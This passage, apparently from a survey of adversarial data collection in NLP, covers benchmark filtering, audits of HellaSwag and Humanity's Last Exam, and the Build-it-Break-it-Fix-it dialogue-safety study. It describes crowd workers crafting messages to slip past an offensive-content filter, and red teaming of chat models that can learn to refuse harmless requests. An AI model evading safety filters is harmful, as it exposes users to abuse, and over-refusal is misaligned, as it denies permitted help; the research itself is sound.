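counting only classifiers that did not train on that item. If 60 of 64 such classifiers get an item right, p is 0.94. The program deletes a batch of the items with the highest p, provided they exceed a set threshold, and starts again with the rest.

AFLite cut SNLI's training data from 550,000 items to 182,000, and the best model's accuracy fell from 92% on the original version to about 62% on the filtered one. Training on the smaller set improved accuracy on some outside tests. For one kind of sentence pair, in which the sentences share many words but one doesn't imply the other, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%. Accuracy on other tests changed little or fell slightly, so the deleted items had also been useful for training.

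### Tests selected against one model

A test made of one model's failures is unfair to that model. Bowman and Dahl (2021) make this criticism in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* and apply it to Dynabench too, which they class as a form of adversarial filtering. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly but fail on different ones. If a benchmark keeps only the 100 questions that the first model got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second 100%, though they are equally accurate on the full set. Researchers then have a reason to build models that differ from the first one, even if they are no better. Bowman and Dahl add that the filter can delete every question about a skill the target model has mastered, so a later model could lose that skill without the benchmark showing it.

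HellaSwag partly answers this objection. It used BERT-Large as the filter, and BERT-Large still scored highest among the models tested, so filtering against BERT had made the questions hard for the other models too. But the other models were weaker to begin with, and the filtering may still have lowered BERT's score more than theirs.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect directly by running AFLite on the test items of four datasets, with each of 18 models in turn as the target. Stronger targets generally produced tests that were harder for all the models. On MultiNLI, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest target. But a model that shared a pretrained base with the target usually dropped several places in the ranking and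 never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of target. Phang and colleagues note that some reordering is to be expected, because a few lucky answers can change the ranking when every model is close to guessing.

They suggest filtering with several different models, testing a wide range of models and never judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it. Bowman and Dahl would rather keep ordinary benchmarks and hold occasional adversarial competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures for each system. This avoids the bias because every system faces its own attack. It also resembles the Build It Break It contest, which struggled to attract entrants.

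### Questions that are hard because they are wrong

Phang and colleagues also found a problem that using several filters does not solve. Five people had labeled each test item in SNLI and MultiNLI, and the stronger the filter, the less those people agreed on the items it kept. Filters cannot separate difficult questions from ambiguous or mislabeled ones.

*What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to review all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions. Claude rejected the official answer in 3.7% of them, rated another ending just as good in 21.1% and rated every ending implausible in 4.1%. Equally good endings were about twice as common in the video questions (31.3%) as in the WikiHow ones (16.3%). People had also found the video questions hard before the extra checking, which suggests that some of the "wrong" endings were valid answers. These figures are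 one model's judgments, but Edwin Chen's earlier check of 300 questions also found errors in 36% of them.

Some faults don't come from the filter. Claude marked the context as ungrammatical in almost 40% of the questions. The contexts came from existing captions and articles. GPT, which Chizhov and colleagues blame, wrote only the wrong endings.

Chizhov and colleagues also removed the context, as others had done with BERT and RoBERTa, and on average 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. They published a corrected subset of 1,525 questions, GoldenSwag, on which the smaller models score below chance without the context. That result is less impressive given that they had deleted the questions that at least seven of their ten test models could answer without the context. GoldenSwag was therefore also filtered against particular models.

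### Screening in Humanity's Last Exam

Test makers still select questions that current models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. Before review, the organisers tested each question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and organisers and experts made the final choice.

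This kind of screening concentrates errors. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 90% of the sound ones. Only 95 sound questions survive. Nearly all 50 faulty ones also survive, because a model would have to make the writer's mistake to match the official answer. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about a third, and the reviewers must find them among problems that few people can solve.

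The number of wrong answers that got through is disputed. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports incorrect or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of 99 closely examined physics questions.

The widest audit is *HLE-Verified*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026). Experts, with models as a cross-check, approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the repaired questions had wrong answers, since the reviewers also looked for unclear wording, missing conditions and faulty notation. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose text or official answer had been wrong. Models helped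 to flag the faults, which may have biased the repairs toward answers that models give, but gains of that size mean that the original exam marked many correct answers as wrong.

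## Attack, retrain and repeat: dialogue safety and the step to Dynabench

The security contest that Build It Break It copied ended with builders repairing the faults that breakers had found. The contest for language systems left out this step. Researchers at Facebook restored it by retraining a model on the attacks that had defeated it, and then had people attack the new version.

### Training a dragon

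Some of the same researchers had already tried collecting data in rounds. *Mastering the Dungeon* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes Mechanical Turker Descent, in which crowd workers compete to supply the best training data. The workers played a text adventure and taught a dragon to follow orders. They chose a series of actions, such as taking a crown from a troll and wearing it, and then wrote the command that should produce them.

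Each round had 30 players. The program trained a separate model for each player, on that player's examples plus the shared examples from earlier rounds, and tested it on the other players' examples. Player i's score was

S(i) = [m × Σⱼ acc(i, j) + T × acc(i, shared)] / [(N − 1) × m + T],

where N is the number of players, j runs over the other players, acc(i, j) is the accuracy of player i's model on player j's examples, m is the size of the smallest player's set and T is the size of a shared test set. Suppose there are three players, m is 10 and T is 20. A model that gets 50% and 30% of the rivals' examples right, and 40% of the shared test, scores (5 + 3 + 8) / 40 = 0.40. The top players won a bonus, and everyone's examples then went into the shared pool.

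The best strategy was to write examples slightly beyond what the player's model could already do. Very easy examples taught the model nothing new and gave rivals easy test items, while very hard ones were no use because the model had to learn from them.

After five rounds, a model trained on the players' data carried out 41.8% of the test commands correctly, compared with 33.4% for a model trained on data from workers who received the same total pay but did not compete. Some of the gain came from players writing more examples than required, but the competitors' model still reached 40.2% when players were limited to ten per round. The advantage came from long commands. On commands that needed four actions, the competitors' model scored 22.6% and the other model 9.4%, while on single actions the other model did slightly better. The test also somewhat favored the competitors' model, since part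 of the test data came from the competitors. On test items from the non-competing workers, the model trained under the ten-example limit led by only 47.8% to 46.1%.

### Two tries to get past the filter

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) turned from teaching a model to attacking one. The model was a BERT-based filter for offensive messages, trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers tried to write messages that the filter would pass as safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. They could earn five points per session, which had no cash value, and had two tries at each point, so a failed first try gave them a hint about the filter's weaknesses.

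After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the filter on the Wikipedia comments and on attacks from every round so far. They did this three times. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the latest one. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no filter to beat.

The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Having to beat two filters instead of one in the later rounds explains little of the drop, because fewer than 1% of messages in those rounds failed only against the original filter. In the third round, 64.9% failed only against the newest filter.

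The attacks also used different language from ordinary offensive messages. A word from a list of obscenities appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary messages, 2.6% of the first-round attacks and 1.2% of the third-round attacks. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the ordinary messages and 9.8% of the third-round attacks. In a hand-sorted sample, the attacks also relied more often on figurative language and knowledge of the world.

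The table gives F1 scores for the original filter and two retrained ones. Each retrained filter learned from 2,400 new offensive messages, because the researchers held back 600 of the 3,000 for tuning and testing. F1 here combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive messages that the filter flags.

| Test | Original filter | Retrained on ordinary messages | Retrained on attacks |
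|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Attacks, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Attacks, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| Attacks, all rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

An attack counted only if the original filter had passed it, so that filter's recall and F1 on the attacks must be zero. For the same reason, the filter retrained after the first round scores zero on the second round's attacks, and the next one scores zero on the third's. Neither of the two retrained filters in the table was used to select the attacks, so they can be compared fairly in that respect. Of the 100 attacks in the third-round test, the filter trained on attacks caught 50 and the one trained on ordinary messages caught 8.

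Training on the attacks made the filter more robust but less precise. On the Wikipedia comments, its recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. Nearly three in ten of the comments the retrained filter flagged were harmless, about twice the share for the original filter. A forum operator would have to decide whether catching more abuse was worth blocking that many harmless posts.

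### Where the safe messages came from

The workers wrote only offensive messages, so Dinan and colleagues took safe ones from ConvAI2, a collection of small talk between strangers. They had two people check each safe message and used nine for every offensive one. A filter could therefore score well by recognizing small talk and flagging everything else.

This cannot explain the whole result. The filter trained on ordinary offensive messages used safe messages from the same source, and it still missed 92 of the 100 third-round attacks. But it may have made the attack-trained filter look better than it was. The workers' falling scores do not rule that out, since a filter that flags anything unlike small talk is also hard to get past. The extra false alarms on Wikipedia are what one would expect from such a filter. A better test would have included harmless messages written by the same workers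 in the same style.

A fourth round raises the same doubt. Workers now saw part of a conversation and had to add an offensive reply. Their average score rose to 2.89, because they could write replies that looked innocent alone but were hurtful in context. A new filter given both the conversation and the reply reached an F1 of 66.4. The same kind of filter still scored 59.0 when given only the reply, which is surprisingly high if the offense depends on the context. Some replies may have been recognizably rude on their own. The filter may also have been able to tell workers' replies from ConvAI2's, much as a classifier could label SNLI's hypotheses without the premise.

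### Adding checkers, then more tasks

Emily Dinan and Jason Weston, who worked on the dialogue study, also co-wrote *Adversarial NLI*, which applied the cycle to natural language inference. A writer received a passage and a label and tried to write a hypothesis that the model would mislabel, with up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Nie and colleagues then had at least two other people check each apparent error.

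In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of the examples, but checkers confirmed model errors on only 18.3% of all examples. The confirmed rate dropped to 8.1% in the second round, when a group of RoBERTa models replaced BERT, and was 8.6% in the third. About half of the apparent errors in those two rounds failed the check. The rate probably did not fall further in the third round because it added news, fiction and other new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate was 6.9%.

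Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues at University College London did something similar for question answering in *Beat the AI* (2020). They ran three separate experiments with increasingly strong models, rather than retraining one model in rounds, and collected 12,000 questions in each. Workers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. The questions that beat stronger models were also harder for people, whose F1 fell from 78.5 on questions written against BiDAF to 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa.

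Bartolo and colleagues also retrained each model on the same data from a different random start. The original BERT had, by design, answered none of its 1,000 validation questions correctly, but the retrained copies got 19.7% exactly right on average. Some of the questions therefore relied on quirks of one training run rather than a general weakness of BERT. Using several models as the target, as Adversarial NLI did in its later rounds, reduces this problem.

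Dynabench used the three rounds of Adversarial NLI as the first three rounds of its inference task, and the questions from *Beat the AI* as the first round of its question-answering task. In the 2021 figures, the error rates for inference (33.2%), question answering (33.7%) and sentiment (35.0%) were similar.

Dynabench's error rate for inference is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. Nie and colleagues reported a confirmed error rate of 9.5% over their three rounds, which contain about 169,000 examples, and Dynabench's inference task had 170,294. Even if every new example had exposed an error, the rate would have risen only to about 10%, so the two papers must have counted differently. Kiela and colleagues do not explain how. Dynabench's higher rate is therefore not evidence that models had become easier to fool.

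Of the four tasks, hate speech was the closest to the dialogue study, and it improved on that study in two ways. Trained analysts wrote the messages and received regular feedback on their work. For about half of the entries after the first round, they also made a small change that turned a hateful message into a harmless one or the reverse. Both kinds of message then came from the same writer in nearly the same words, so the model could not rely on their source to tell them apart. After four rounds, the model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. The sentiment task borrowed the 2017 contest's idea of editing sentences from real reviews. Workers who did this produced more varied language than workers who wrote from scratch.

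The Dynabench paper acknowledges input from Dinan, Weston and Kyunghyun Cho, who was a builder in that contest. Weston and Douwe Kiela, who led Dynabench, had also worked on Mechanical Turker Descent.

### Do attacks make good training data?

Dynabench's makers hoped adversarial examples would produce better models as well as harder tests. Nie and colleagues had some early evidence for this. When they replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same amount of adversarial data, RoBERTa's accuracy on the first-round development set rose from 48.0% to 73.3%, and its accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI stayed the same. However, the gain was on examples collected in the same way as the new training data.

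*Beat the AI* showed that training only on adversarial questions can hurt performance on ordinary ones. RoBERTa scored 82.8 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, but 80.0, 75.1 and 72.1 after training on questions written to defeat BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa respectively. Questions written against stronger models resembled ordinary questions less. The loss disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set.

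Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran an experiment to separate the effect of the collection method from differences between workers and passages. They randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model. All three worked from the same pool of passages for the same base pay, and the first two earned an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each method.

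Adversarial training again helped on adversarial tests. On the questions that *Beat the AI* had collected against RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT got 21.9% exactly right, compared with 12.8% for one trained on ordinary questions. But training on ordinary questions gave BERT significantly higher scores on nine of twelve outside datasets, by more than ten points on six of them. On biomedical questions, for example, BERT scored 35.1% when trained on ordinary questions and 23.5% when trained on adversarial ones.

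The writers' incentives probably explain much of this. BERT seems to have been good at finding dates, so people who wanted to fool it avoided asking for them. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Training on questions that fooled BERT therefore gives a model few examples of something users often ask. Kaushik and colleagues also found that a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions, including those that BERT had answered correctly, usually made better training data than the successful attacks alone, so discarding the failed attacks seems to make the skew worse.

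Their study covered only one round, and its target models never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked whether many rounds would help, since writers must look for new weaknesses once retraining has fixed the old ones. To make twenty rounds feasible, they used only ten passages. One group of workers wrote hypotheses against a model that the researchers retrained after every round, a second against a model they never retrained, and a third with no model. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses. The test set contained about 1,000 examples that specialists had written without a model, so its design did not favor the adversarial groups.

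For the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. Its results then leveled off, and the adversarial data did better. After twenty rounds, the model trained on attacks against the changing target reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for that model. People scored 93.2%. The attacks were also more varied, and a classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.7% on them, against 75.4% on the ordinary data, which suggests they had fewer annotation artifacts. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but buying more ordinary examples would probably not have closed the gap, because adding them had stopped improving the model much.

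The advantage did not extend beyond the ten passages. On MultiNLI and another outside test, all three final models did about as well as Wallace and colleagues' starting model. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. Repeated attack can make a model more reliable on material that the attackers cover thoroughly, but neither study found a general improvement on unrelated tests. For a good all-purpose question answerer, it makes sense to mix in plenty of ordinary data. Narrow gains are more useful in a safety filter, because some of its users will attack it in much the same way as the workers did.

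### From filters to chat models

Dinan and colleagues suggested applying their cycle to models that write text as well as to filters that judge it. Developers of chat models now do this and call it red teaming. People, often using other models, try to get a chat model to produce harmful answers, and the developers use the successful attempts to retrain it or improve the filters around it. The same trade-off applies, since a chat model can learn to refuse harmless requests, just as the dialogue filter learned to flag harmless comments.

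Free text also makes the attacks harder to score, because a chat model can go wrong in many ways, whereas a filter's answer only has to be checked against the right label. Kiela and colleagues foresaw this problem when they limited Dynabench to tasks with a clear right answer. They suggested that the person writing the prompt could judge whether the reply was good enough.

MLCommons later merged Dynabench with DataPerf, a set of contests for improving datasets, in a working group on data-centric machine learning. In 2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still named Dynabench as the platform for the group's benchmarks and listed adversarial data collection among its methods.
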